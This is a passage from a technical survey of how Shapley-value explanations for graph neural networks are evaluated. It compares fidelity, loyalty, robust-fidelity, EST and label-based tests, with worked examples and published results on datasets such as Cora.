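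A curve over many thresholds, such as precision against recall or a fidelity measure against sparsity, is more informative than results at one or two thresholds. It shows whether one method leads at every explanation size or whether the better method depends on how large an explanation the user wants. Akkas and Azad give such curves for *GNNShap*, but their main tables use a different rule for each fidelity measure. For an average Cora target with 159 edges, one rule keeps about 111 edges as the explanation and the other selects ten, so the two fidelity scores describe different sets of edges.

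When a comparison needs a single setting, all methods should return sets of the same size. *GInX-Eval* (2023) bases this size on the known correct explanations where they exist, which still reveals the size of the answer, but equally to every method. Size must also be counted the same way for every method. SubgraphX's evaluation turns edge masks into node sets by taking both ends of each important edge, so two edges can become three or four nodes. If the edges all lead directly to the target, the target takes up one of the places in the set.

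Comparing explanations of the same size can still favour some methods. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) gave every method the same number of edges. SubgraphX and the paper's own method had to return connected pieces of the graph, while GNNExplainer's top edges could be scattered. Scattered edges cannot contain a complete pattern such as a ring, so GNNExplainer was marked down for lacking a connectivity rule as well as for its scores. The paper therefore treats the results as a description of how the methods behave under a strict size limit, not as a general ranking.

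## Measuring faithfulness by removing or keeping nodes

Once a rule has turned the scores into an explanation set, we can test that set by altering the graph and running the GNN again. If the prediction depends on the set, deleting its nodes should change the output, and keeping only those nodes should leave the output much the same. Both tests compare the GNN's outputs on the original and altered graphs, so neither needs the neighbours' true labels.

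### Necessity and sufficiency

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) splits faithfulness into two requirements. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the input changes the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output. Practical metrics relax both conditions by testing only certain changes and measuring how far the output moves.

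The most common pair of measures, Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, tries one change each. Let $N$ be the target's neighbours, $E$ the explanation set, and $v(S)$ the probability of the originally predicted class when only the neighbours in $S$ are present. Then

$$\text{Fidelity}^+=|v(N)-v(N\setminus E)|,\qquad \text{Fidelity}^-=|v(N)-v(E)|.$$

Studies average these values over many targets. A high Fidelity+ indicates necessity, and a low Fidelity− indicates sufficiency. In the decision form, only a change in the predicted class $\hat y$ counts:

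$$\text{Fidelity}^+=\mathbb{1}[\hat y(N\setminus E)\neq\hat y(N)],\qquad \text{Fidelity}^-=\mathbb{1}[\hat y(E)\neq\hat y(N)].$$

*GInX-Eval* defines both forms with the true label instead of the predicted class. The decision form then shows no change when a model switches from one wrong class to another. Akkas and Azad use the predicted class because they want to explain the model's behaviour, whether its predictions are right or wrong.

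In the running example, the score with all three neighbours is 1. The table uses this raw score instead of a probability.

| Set $E$ | Score without $E$ | Score with only $E$ | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ (decision) | Fidelity− (decision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\{b\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{c\}$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{a,b\}$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
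| $\{a,c\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The set $\{a\}$ gets the ideal result, 1 and 0. The sets $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ tie at 1 and 1. Keeping only $\{a,b\}$ raises the score to 2 and preserves class 1, while keeping only $\{a,c\}$ lowers it to 0 and loses the class. They tie because the absolute value removes the direction of the change. For the same reason, $c$ has a Fidelity+ of 1, even though deleting it makes the prediction stronger.

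Some papers leave out the absolute value. *BAGEL* does so under the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", and Feng and colleagues do so under the usual names. The signed Fidelity− distinguishes $\{a,b\}$, which scores −1, from $\{a,c\}$, which scores 1. But lower values count as better, so $\{a,b\}$ scores better than $\{a\}$, even though $\{a\}$ reproduces the output exactly. Averaging can also hide errors, because a target at −1 and a target at 1 average to 0, which looks perfect. The decision form avoids both problems but ignores every change too small to flip the class.

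The whole neighbourhood also gets the ideal result, so these measures mean little unless the sets being compared have the same size. Necessity and sufficiency can also conflict. In the earlier example, one neighbour that mentions "evolution" is enough for the prediction, and the target has two. Either one is sufficient, but deleting only that one changes nothing. An explanation that keeps only the top-ranked node therefore gets a Fidelity+ of 0, even when the Shapley values are correct. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves more generally that an explanation has some necessity only if it overlaps with every minimal sufficient set. A low Fidelity+ can thus be due to redundant evidence in the graph instead of a bad explanation.

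### Randomising the rest

RDT-fidelity is the survival rate that Funke and colleagues used to compare three thresholds. It leaves every node and edge in place and randomises only the features outside the explanation:

$$\mathcal F(E)=\Pr_Z\big[\hat y(X\odot M+Z\odot(1-M))=\hat y(X)\big].$$

$M$ is 1 for features in the explanation and 0 for the others, and $Z$ holds random features drawn from the dataset. In the running example, suppose each neighbour outside $E$ sends 2, 1 or −1 with equal probability. The predicted class then stays the same 100% of the time for $\{a,b\}$, 89% for $\{a\}$, 67% for $\{a,c\}$ and 63% for the empty set. So $\{a,b\}$ scores higher than $\{a\}$, although $\{a\}$ had the better Fidelity−, and $\{a,c\}$ scores only slightly higher than the empty set.

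*BAGEL* includes an empty explanation for this reason. For a GCN on Cora, Zorro scored 0.97, GNNExplainer 0.71 and plain gradients 0.15, the same as the empty explanation. On PubMed, which has three classes to Cora's seven, the empty explanation scored 0.36. Zorro's lead is expected because it builds its explanations to score well on this measure. *BAGEL* tested nine explainers, none of them based on Shapley values.

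*BAGEL* argues that replacing features with random ones from the dataset keeps the altered inputs within the data distribution. This holds for each word separately, but a paper made of words drawn from all over Cora could still be unlike any real paper.

### Fidelity results for Shapley explainers

The broadest comparison comes from the *GNNShap* paper. Akkas and Azad trained two-layer GCNs on six graphs: three citation networks, two co-authorship networks and a network of Facebook pages. They explained the predictions for the first 100 test nodes of each graph, except those with fewer than two edges, and repeated every experiment five times. They deleted the ten highest-ranked edges to measure Fidelity+ and the lowest-ranked 30% to measure Fidelity−. The table shows results for three of the six graphs.

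| Explainer | Fidelity+ Cora | Fidelity+ PubMed | Fidelity+ Facebook | Fidelity− Cora | Fidelity− PubMed | Fidelity− Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.175 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| GraphSVX's sampling rule in GNNShap's program, 10,000 samples | 0.200 | 0.131 | 0.168 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| GraphSVX, 1,000 samples | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.061 |
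| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.039 |

On Cora, deleting the ten edges GNNShap ranked highest changed the predicted probability by about 21 percentage points on average. GNNShap had the best Fidelity− on all six graphs and the best Fidelity+ on all but PubMed, where GraphSVX did slightly better.

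The direct comparison with GraphSVX is uneven because GraphSVX used a tenth as many samples, and Akkas and Azad had to convert its node scores to edge scores by averaging the scores of the two nodes each edge connects. The second row is a fairer comparison, since it changes only the sampling rule. In that row, GNNShap's advantage in Fidelity+ nearly disappears (0.206 against 0.200 on Cora), but its advantage in Fidelity− remains very large. Both rules find the most influential edges, but GraphSVX's rule often ranks edges that matter among the least important. A plausible reason is that the same estimation error disrupts the order of edges with scores near 0 more than the order of the top ten.

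Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 50,000 made little difference to GNNShap's Fidelity+, which stayed at 0.206 on Cora and rose from 0.061 to 0.066 on Reddit, a much larger graph. On Reddit, GNNExplainer scored 0.003 and GraphSVX did not finish within five hours. The comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much deleting ten random edges would change the output.

The main independent evidence on SubgraphX, which scores connected groups of nodes, is a 2023 replication by Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. Using their own implementation, they confirmed that SubgraphX performs better than GNNExplainer on MUTAG, a set of molecules, and found the same on the Karate Club, a small social network. SubgraphX took about seven times as long as GNNExplainer. Their experiments were smaller than the original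 ones, so the replication supports the ranking of the two methods on these datasets but not all of the original claims.

In 2026, Feng and colleagues reported higher Fidelity+ and lower Fidelity− for APEX, which computes Aumann–Shapley values, than for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Grad-CAM, FlowX and Integrated Gradients. They used five datasets and compared the methods at equal sparsity. They shuffled the features of masked nodes within each graph rather than deleting the nodes, and averaged over ten shuffles. The comparison did not include GNNShap or GraphSVX, so it does not change their ranking. Feng and colleagues also present the result as applying to the whole framework, which combines a purpose-built network with its scores, so it is weak evidence about Shapley-type scores for ordinary GNNs.

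### Deleting neighbours step by step

Fidelity tests one set at a time, which leaves most of the ranking unexamined. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, test the order of the neighbours instead. They delete the highest-ranked 10% of a target's neighbours, then the highest-ranked 20%, and so on. Loyalty is the proportion of targets whose predicted class is still the original one after $k$% of the deletions:

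$$l_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)}=\hat y_i\big].$$

Wrong predictions are counted too, since the model also relied on some of the input to make them. If the ranking is good, loyalty should fall quickly, while inverse loyalty, which removes the lowest-ranked neighbours first, should fall late. The probability forms replace the indicator with $|p_i^{(k)}-p_i|$, the change in the probability of the original class, so they should rise early in the normal order and late in the inverse order.

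In the running example, if we delete $a$ first, the prediction is no longer class 1. If we start from the lowest signed score, we can delete $c$ and then $b$, and the prediction stays class 1. With absolute scores, $b$ and $c$ tie. If we delete $b$ first, the prediction changes, returns to class 1 when we also delete $c$, and changes again when we delete $a$. Anyone who applies these measures to Shapley values must therefore first decide how to treat signs. Llorente and colleagues did not face this question because none of their six explainers uses Shapley values, and they defined importance as a number from 0 to 1.

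They summarise each curve by the area under it. These are results for a GCN on Cora.

| Explainer | Self-loops | Loyalty (lower is better) | Inverse loyalty (higher is better) | Loyalty, probabilities (higher is better) | Inverse loyalty, probabilities (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | yes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| GNNExplainer | yes | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| PGExplainer | yes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
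| Saliency | no | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| GNNExplainer | no | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| PGExplainer | no | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Three other gradient-based methods scored almost the same as saliency. Llorente and colleagues conclude that gradients do better than GNNExplainer on the probability measures. In this table, that is true only of the inverse order, where gradients are better at finding neighbours that hardly matter. GNNExplainer is slightly better at finding the neighbours that matter most.

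A random order has the same expected curve in both directions, so a gap of zero between loyalty and inverse loyalty also serves as a baseline. PGExplainer has no gap with self-loops. Without them, its gap is slightly negative, although its loyalty alone looks fairly good.

Self-loops also determine how far loyalty can fall. With them, about 75% of Cora predictions stay the same after every neighbour is deleted, because the target's own words remain, compared with only 17% without them. But when Llorente and colleagues deleted only the neighbours to which saliency had given a non-zero score, 61% stayed the same. They conclude that one should not use gradient-based explainers on such models.

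The chain $v-w-u$, with $v$ as the target, suggests that gradients can miss the effect of deleting a node. Without self-loops, two layers bring $v$ no features from $w$, so the gradient for $w$ is 0. But if we delete $u$ and keep $w$, $v$ still gets its own features back through $w$. If we delete $w$ as well, $v$ gets nothing. The score of 0 is therefore correct for the effect of $w$'s features but not for the effect of its presence. Shapley values have the same problem if absent nodes are given average features, but not if they are deleted.

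### Graphs unlike the training data

When deleting nodes changes the output, the cause may be that important evidence was lost or that the remaining graph is unlike those the model was trained on. *GInX-Eval* gives an example in which a model received only the explanatory fragments of toxic molecules. These were valid toxic fragments, but the model's internal vectors for them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified them as non-toxic.

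The fidelity rankings in *GInX-Eval* were erratic as well. On one synthetic dataset, random explanations had the best faithfulness score. On a dataset of handwritten digits, an estimator that ranks edges in the opposite order to the known answer scored best. These results alone don't prove that strange inputs caused the erratic rankings, since the model may not have relied on the edges in the known answer.

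The paper's remedy is fine-tuning. It removes the top-ranked fraction $t$ of explanatory edges from every training and test graph, trains the model further on the reduced graphs, and computes

$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{test accuracy}(t).$$

A high value means that the removed edges carried information the model could not recover from the rest of the graph. On a synthetic dataset where each graph contains either a house or a grid, removing edges outside these patterns reduced accuracy only without fine-tuning. Removing the patterns themselves reduced accuracy sharply with or without fine-tuning.

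Across the real and synthetic datasets, random deletion removed more informative edges than Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer. The explainers tested included SubgraphX, but none of them gives each edge its own Shapley value.

Fine-tuning solves the problem of strange inputs by changing the model, which is a serious drawback for a test of faithfulness. Suppose a GNN uses only neighbour $p$, and another neighbour $q$ always contains the same words. Deleting $p$ changes the original model's output, but a fine-tuned model can learn to use $q$ instead and lose no accuracy. The edge to $p$ then appears uninformative even though the original model relied on it. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges that correlated edges can mask each other. Its score measures what a model could learn from the remaining data, so it is weaker evidence of what the original model used.

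One can also reply that an unfamiliar input still reveals the function the model computes. If deleting a supposedly irrelevant edge changes the output, the output did depend on that edge, at least through its effect on the structure of the graph. Whether this dependence matters to the user varies with the graph. Half of a benzene ring is not a molecule the model would be given, but a paper with fewer citations is an ordinary input, since neighbourhoods on Cora vary widely in size. The objection therefore applies less strongly to neighbours in a citation network, unless a test removes nearly all of them.

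Robust fidelity is a compromise that does not change the model. To test sufficiency, it deletes random subsets of the edges outside the explanation and averages the change in output. To test necessity, it deletes random subsets of the explanation. Deleting only subsets keeps the altered graphs closer to the original, and the method applies to Shapley explanations without modification.

### Scores and tests built from the same removals

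Shapley methods have an advantage in these tests. For one neighbour $i$, the signed Fidelity+ is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which is $i$'s marginal contribution when it joins last. The Shapley value averages this contribution with $i$'s contributions at other positions in the joining order. For a larger set $E$, $v(E)$ and $v(N\setminus E)$ are the kind of coalition values to which GNNShap fits its regression. GNNShap computes its scores by dropping edges, and Akkas and Azad test those scores the same way. Saliency uses only small changes to features, so it may score lower partly because it measures a different kind of importance.

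A method can easily improve its fidelity score by optimizing fidelity directly. In their replication of SubgraphX, Mahlau and colleagues replaced its Shapley-based score with fidelity itself, and fidelity improved significantly. An exhaustive search for the set with the best fidelity would rank first in every comparison of this kind.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, make the connection between score and test explicit. They define unfaithfulness as the squared error when an explanation predicts how the output changes under random perturbations. For scores that add up, and for deletions of a random set $T$ of neighbours, their definition becomes

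$$\Delta(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i-\big(v(N)-v(N\setminus T)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This measure has advantages over fidelity because it uses the sign and size of every score and needs no threshold. But a formula gives the scores that minimise it, and that formula has the same least-squares form as GNNShap's regression. In the running example, if all eight deletions are equally likely, the Shapley values 1, 0.5 and −0.5 have an error of 0.125, the lowest possible for any three scores. Wang and colleagues report that their explainer, KEC, was up to a thousand times more faithful than earlier methods, but a large part of that result follows from building KEC to minimise this measure.

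Overlap does not guarantee a good fidelity score. For example, a top-2 rule based on absolute Shapley values may return $\{a,c\}$, which fails the sufficiency test in the decision form. A poor score is therefore still informative about a Shapley explanation, and more informative than a good score. Some overlap is unavoidable, because any faithful score has to reflect how the model responds to changes in its input.

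It helps to test scores with a change that wasn't used to compute them. Feng and colleagues come closer to this by scaling features up from zero to compute scores, then shuffling features between nodes to test them. Such a test can also be unfair. A neighbour like $w$ in the chain, which matters only because it passes on messages, would get a high score from a deletion game but appear useless when a test shuffles its features.

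### The choice of perturbation

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that, for a suitable model and graph, changing which perturbations are allowed can move an explanation's measured necessity or sufficiency across the measure's entire range. They argue that a bank that certifies its explanations as faithful should therefore have to disclose how it tested them.

Even in the running example, switching from Fidelity− to robust fidelity moves $\{a\}$ from the best of three sets to the worst. Fidelity− is 0 for $\{a\}$, the best possible, because deleting both $b$ and $c$ leaves the score at 1. It is 1 for $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$, because deleting only one of $b$ and $c$ moves the score to 0 or 2. If robust fidelity deletes each neighbour outside the set with probability 0.3, exactly one of the two is missing 42% of the time for $\{a\}$, so the average change is 0.42. For $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$,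 it is only 0.3.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues compared three GNNs that produce their own explanations. On one split of a synthetic dataset, the top two models had sufficiency scores of 81 and 78 with one set of perturbations and 82 and 84 with another. The standard deviations were up to 3 points, so this change in ranking could be noise. The rankings in *GInX-Eval* are more relevant to post-hoc explainers. *GInX-Eval* removed edges either by deleting them or by setting their weights to zero, and the top three explainers differed between the two methods on every dataset but one.

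Fidelity+ also fails to penalise irrelevant nodes in an explanation, a defect that the same proofs cover. Suppose a fourth neighbour $d$ sends a signal of 0. The sets $\{a\}$ and $\{a,d\}$ then have the same Fidelity+, and so would $a$ with a hundred neighbours like $d$. Robust fidelity has the same defect, because its chance of deleting $a$ does not depend on how many irrelevant neighbours are included. The proposed correction is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. With one deletion, the average change is 1 for $\{a\}$ and 0.5 for $\{a,d\}$. In an experiment with a self-explainable GNN called GSAT, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% changed robust fidelity only from 18 to 21, while the corrected measure fell from 54 to 34.

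These proofs hold however the explanation was chosen, so they apply to sets made from Shapley values. The defect does less harm in the *GNNShap* comparison, because every method there had to select exactly ten edges and an irrelevant edge took the place of a useful one. It matters a great deal when a threshold is used and explanations can differ in size between methods.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that for an injective GNN, one whose layers never map two different neighbourhoods to the same vector, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's class is its entire $L$-step neighbourhood. This neighbourhood is the same whatever weights the model has learned, so it explains nothing. A useful explanation has to give up some faithfulness to become smaller, so a test has to report both faithfulness and size.

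### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

A good test should at least reject an explanation that has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) checked whether tests do this, using self-explainable GNNs. In these models, an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph.

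In RBGV, the simplest dataset, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. An extractor can count the colours, then pass on the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier can predict the label from the node it receives. The model is then always right, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph, whatever the label.

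Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained three types of model to produce explanations of this kind on four datasets, then measured how often each test rejected them (ideally 100% of the time).

| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV (coloured nodes) | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| MNISTsp (digits) | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 4–5% | 21–70% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
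| SST2P (sentences) | 9–44% | 8–51% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is the paper's own measure. It keeps the explanation and tries many combinations of the other nodes and edges, not just all or none of them, then reports the largest change. For an ordinary GNN it would be

$$\text{EST}(E)=\max_{E\subseteq S\subseteq N} d\big(f(N),f(S)\big),$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output for coalition $S$ and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. Since there are too many coalitions to try them all, the experiments used 50 altered graphs for each explanation. A larger budget raised the rejection rate to about 65% in cases where it had been near 50%.

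A test that rejected every explanation would also score 100% in this table, so results for good explanations matter too. When a normally trained GSAT model highlighted the actual digit in MNISTsp, EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. Still, EST is strict because it uses the largest change, so one strange altered graph is enough to make it reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to accept an unfaithful explanation than to reject a faithful one. EST also cannot detect when an explanation includes unnecessary parts of the graph. On the sentence data, GSAT returned the whole graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

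This failure does not transfer directly to post-hoc Shapley scores, because an ordinary GNN has no separate extractor that could encode the answer. If treating a node as absent means deleting it, a neighbour that never affects the output has an exact Shapley value of 0. The study tested no post-hoc explainers, so its rejection rates don't measure how often Shapley explanations are wrong.

The weakness of testing a single alteration does transfer. In the running example, Fidelity− accepts $\{a\}$ only because the effects of $b$ and $c$ cancel. EST, applied to the predicted class, rejects $\{a\}$ because adding $c$ alone changes the prediction from class 1. It accepts $\{a,b\}$, for which the prediction stays class 1 whether or not $c$ is present, and rejects $\{a,c\}$. EST is a demanding test for a top-k set of Shapley scores, and it requires only the model's outputs.

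Even EST relies on altered graphs, so deliberate deception is possible in principle. Someone could train a GNN to behave differently on graphs with deleted edges, as in the attack on SHAP that Kumar and colleagues cite. The GNN's Shapley values would then look harmless, and a fidelity test that used the same deletions would confirm them.

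## Neighbours' true labels as the reference

Fidelity tests compare a model's outputs with one another. One can also check an explanation against the neighbours' labels in the dataset. If a GNN assigns a paper to genetic algorithms, one might expect the neighbours with high Shapley values to be genetic-algorithms papers too. This expectation seems reasonable on a homophilous graph such as Cora, and anyone with the dataset can check it without running the model again.

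No published study seems to have run this label test in full on Shapley scores. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have used separately.

### The procedure

Take a trained GNN and a target node $v$ with predicted class $\hat y_v$.

1. Compute the Shapley value $\phi_j$ of each direct neighbour $j$, with the model's score for class $\hat y_v$ as the output.
2. Apply a rule fixed in advance, such as $\phi_j \ge t$, to get the explanation set $E_v$.
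3. Collect the neighbours whose true label equals the target's predicted class. This is the reference set, $R_v=\{j\in N(v): y_j=\hat y_v\}$.
4. Compute the precision and recall of $E_v$ against $R_v$, and compare the precision with the base rate, $r_v=|R_v|/|N(v)|$, which is the expected precision of a random choice.

The third step compares the neighbours' true labels with the target's predicted label. If the model classifies the target correctly, $r_v$ is the target's homophily. If the model is wrong, the reference set contains the neighbours whose true label is the wrongly predicted class, and $r_v$ can be very different from the homophily.

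A signed version of the test needs no threshold. Neighbours from the predicted class should have positive scores, and all other neighbours should have negative ones. The test measures the proportion of neighbours with the expected sign. It gives a neighbour that scores 0.001 as much weight as one that scores 1, so when scores are estimated, the result can depend on noise in the signs of neighbours that hardly matter.

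### The result for the running example

Suppose the three neighbours have the true labels 1, 0 and 1. The model predicts class 1, as before.

| Neighbour | Signal | Shapley value | True label | Expected sign | Actual sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | + | + |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | − | + |
| $c$ | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | + | − |

The reference set is $\{a,c\}$. A threshold of 0.25 gives the explanation set $\{a,b\}$, which contains one correct neighbour and misses the other, so precision and recall are both 1/2. A random pair of neighbours has an expected precision and recall of 2/3, so the exact Shapley values do worse than chance.

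The signed version gives a similar result. Only one of the three signs is as expected, whereas assigning two pluses and one minus at random would get 5/9 of the signs right on average.

These scores are exact, so estimation error cannot be the reason. Neighbour $b$ does raise the model's score for class 1, and $c$ does lower it. An explanation consisting of $a$ and $c$ would pass the label test perfectly, but the model predicts class 0 when only those two neighbours are present.

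The threshold also affects whether the explanation does better than chance. At 0.75 the explanation set is $\{a\}$, which does better than chance, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Ranking by absolute value with a threshold of 0.25 selects all three neighbours, so precision equals the base rate and recall is 1.

### Which base rate to use

*ASEHybrid* (2026) points out that raw homophily is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the number of classes and how unequal their sizes are. The same is true of precision in the label test. Suppose 90% of the accounts in a payment network are legitimate and links form without regard to fraud. Two linked accounts then share a label 82% of the time. A random neighbour is correct 90% of the time for a target that the model classifies as legitimate, but only 10% of the time for one that it classifies as fraudulent.

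*ASEHybrid* uses a version of homophily that adjusts for the mix of labels. A similar adjustment for precision is

$$\frac{\text{precision}-r_v}{1-r_v},$$

which is 0 on average for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. For $\{a,b\}$ in the running example it is −0.5.

The formula is undefined when all of a target's neighbours belong to the predicted class. Such a target is useless for the test because any explanation set has a precision of 1. This must happen often on Cora, where papers have four neighbours on average. *Neighbor Enhanced Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Classification and Recommendation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 85% of Cora's edges join papers with the same label. If each neighbour independently had an 85% chance of sharing the target's label, 52% of papers with four neighbours would have only same-label neighbours. The true proportion is probably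 higher because labels cluster.

The reference set can also be empty. In the blue-and-orange graph described earlier, every edge joins nodes of different classes, so no correctly classified node has a neighbour from its predicted class.

Combining targets can create a false success. Suppose one target has ten neighbours, all from its predicted class, and another has ten neighbours of which two are. Overall, 60% of the neighbours are correct. If a fixed threshold selects five neighbours of the first target and one of the second, and the selection within each target is no better than random, the expected precision is still 87% (5.2 correct out of 6). The explainer appears to beat the base rate by 27 points only because it selected more neighbours where all of them were correct. To avoid this, the baseline should be computed separately for each target:

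$$\text{expected correct choices}=\sum_v |E_v|\,r_v.$$

In this example it is also 5.2, so the apparent advantage disappears.

A random baseline is needed even when correct answers are much rarer. On most of the datasets with known explanations in *GInX-Eval*, deleting random edges hurt the fine-tuned model about as much as deleting the known correct ones. *GInX-Eval* attributes this partly to random sets including a few of the correct edges. With a base rate of 85%, random sets would consist mostly of correct answers.

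### Explaining the target's true class

Some studies explain the model's score for the target's true class, whereas the label test explains the score for the predicted class. Akkas and Azad allow either in their general definition of a GNN explanation, but use predicted classes in their experiments.

The choice matters only when the model is wrong. A GCN with 81.5% accuracy on Cora misclassifies 185 of the 1,000 test papers. Suppose the target's true class in the running example is 0. The probability of class 0 is 1 minus the probability of class 1, so all the Shapley values for probability change sign, to −0.237 for $a$, −0.114 for $b$ and 0.106 for $c$. Only neighbour $c$ now supports the class being explained.

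A neighbour's Shapley values for all the classes add up to 0, because the class probabilities always add up to 1. With more than two classes, its score for the true class need not be the reverse of its score for the predicted class. If a cited paper in Cora scores 0.12 for a wrongly predicted subject, its scores for the other six subjects total −0.12, but its score for the true subject could still be positive. The cited paper would then have pushed the model towards both the wrong subject and the right one, and away from some of the others.

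Amara and colleagues say users of explanations need to make this choice, which they call the "explanation focus". A user may want to understand the model or the phenomenon behind the data. *PowerGraph* focuses on the phenomenon and explains the true class. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for models that predict missing facts in a knowledge graph, does the same and measures how well its explanations support the true answer. It uses fidelity measures separately, to assess what the model did. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) argues that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, since a model may have learned patterns that differ from the labels people assign.

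Shapley values for the true class can still describe the model accurately. They show which neighbours moved its prediction towards or away from the right answer, which helps in studying its mistakes. But they use only the target's label and do not require a neighbour to belong to a particular class.

### Accuracy as the payoff

Data valuation measures how much each piece of data contributes to a model's performance. The payoff $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy when only the data in $S$ are available, so it depends on the labels.

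For a single target, accuracy is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true class of the target in the running example is 1, this payoff is the same as the yes-or-no decision, and the Shapley values are 0.833, 0.333 and −0.167. If the true class is 0, all three values change sign. $a$ then goes from the most valuable neighbour to the most harmful one, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

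Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation*, apply this idea to the neighbours of test nodes. The trained GNN stays fixed. Its accuracy on the test nodes is unknown because the test labels are missing. Their method, SGUL, therefore estimates the payoff from quantities that don't require those labels, such as the model's confidence, the gap between its top two classes and the similarity of linked nodes.

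SGUL assumes that accuracy is roughly a weighted sum of these quantities, $U(S)=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x(S)$. Shapley values are linear, so a neighbour's value is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values for the separate quantities:

$$\phi_i(U)=\mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\psi_i.$$

The method learns the weights on a validation graph with known labels, fitting them to reproduce the Shapley values based on true accuracy there. It then applies the weights to the test graph. It uses only orders of adding nodes in which each added node is connected to a target, so its scores can differ from ordinary Shapley values.

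Chi and colleagues evaluate the scores by removing the highest-valued nodes first and tracking accuracy, with a lower area under the curve being better. In tests with two GNNs on seven datasets, fitting the Shapley values directly did better than fitting accuracy in 10 of 14 cases. Their comparison with other methods is harder to interpret, because they credit SGUL both with a steep early fall in accuracy and with keeping accuracy higher as nodes are removed, and the latter would be worse on their own measure.

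Removing nodes in this way resembles the loyalty test of Llorente and colleagues, except that loyalty measures how many predictions stay the same, while accuracy measures how many are correct. Loyalty falls whenever deleting a neighbour changes a prediction, but accuracy rises if the change corrects a mistake and stays the same if it replaces one wrong class with another. A neighbour can therefore affect the prediction yet have no value as data. SGUL explains performance without requiring labels for the neighbours it scores.

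### Do same-class neighbours support the prediction?

Chen, Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that they do. They call neighbours with the target's true label "positive" and the others "negative". In a simplified GNN that averages its neighbours' signals, the expected result for a target is

$$r\mu^+ + (1-r)\mu^-,$$

where $r$ is the proportion of positive neighbours and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average signals of the two groups. They assume that $\mu^+$ is above the threshold for the correct class and $\mu^-$ is below it. More positive neighbours then make a correct prediction more likely.

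The assumption is plausible for a homophilous graph, but it is about averages and may not hold for every target. In the running example, if the prediction is correct, the positive neighbours $a$ and $c$ send an average signal of 0.5, while the negative neighbour $b$ sends 1.

To improve the graph, Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pairs of nodes with the same label. They deleted edges between nodes that it predicted had different labels, and added edges between nodes two steps apart that it predicted had the same label. A GCN's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.3% on Cora and from 78.5% to 87.8% on PubMed. This supports the idea that same-class neighbours help performance, although the model trained on the original graph may have used neighbours differently from the one trained on the altered graph.

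The classifier's results also show how much improvement over the base rate is possible. The last column is adjusted for chance as described earlier.

| Graph | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Precision adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85% | 93% | 85% | 0.53 |
| CiteSeer | 74% | 82% | 89% | 0.31 |
| PubMed | 80% | 93% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Reddit | 78% | 97% | 98% | 0.86 |

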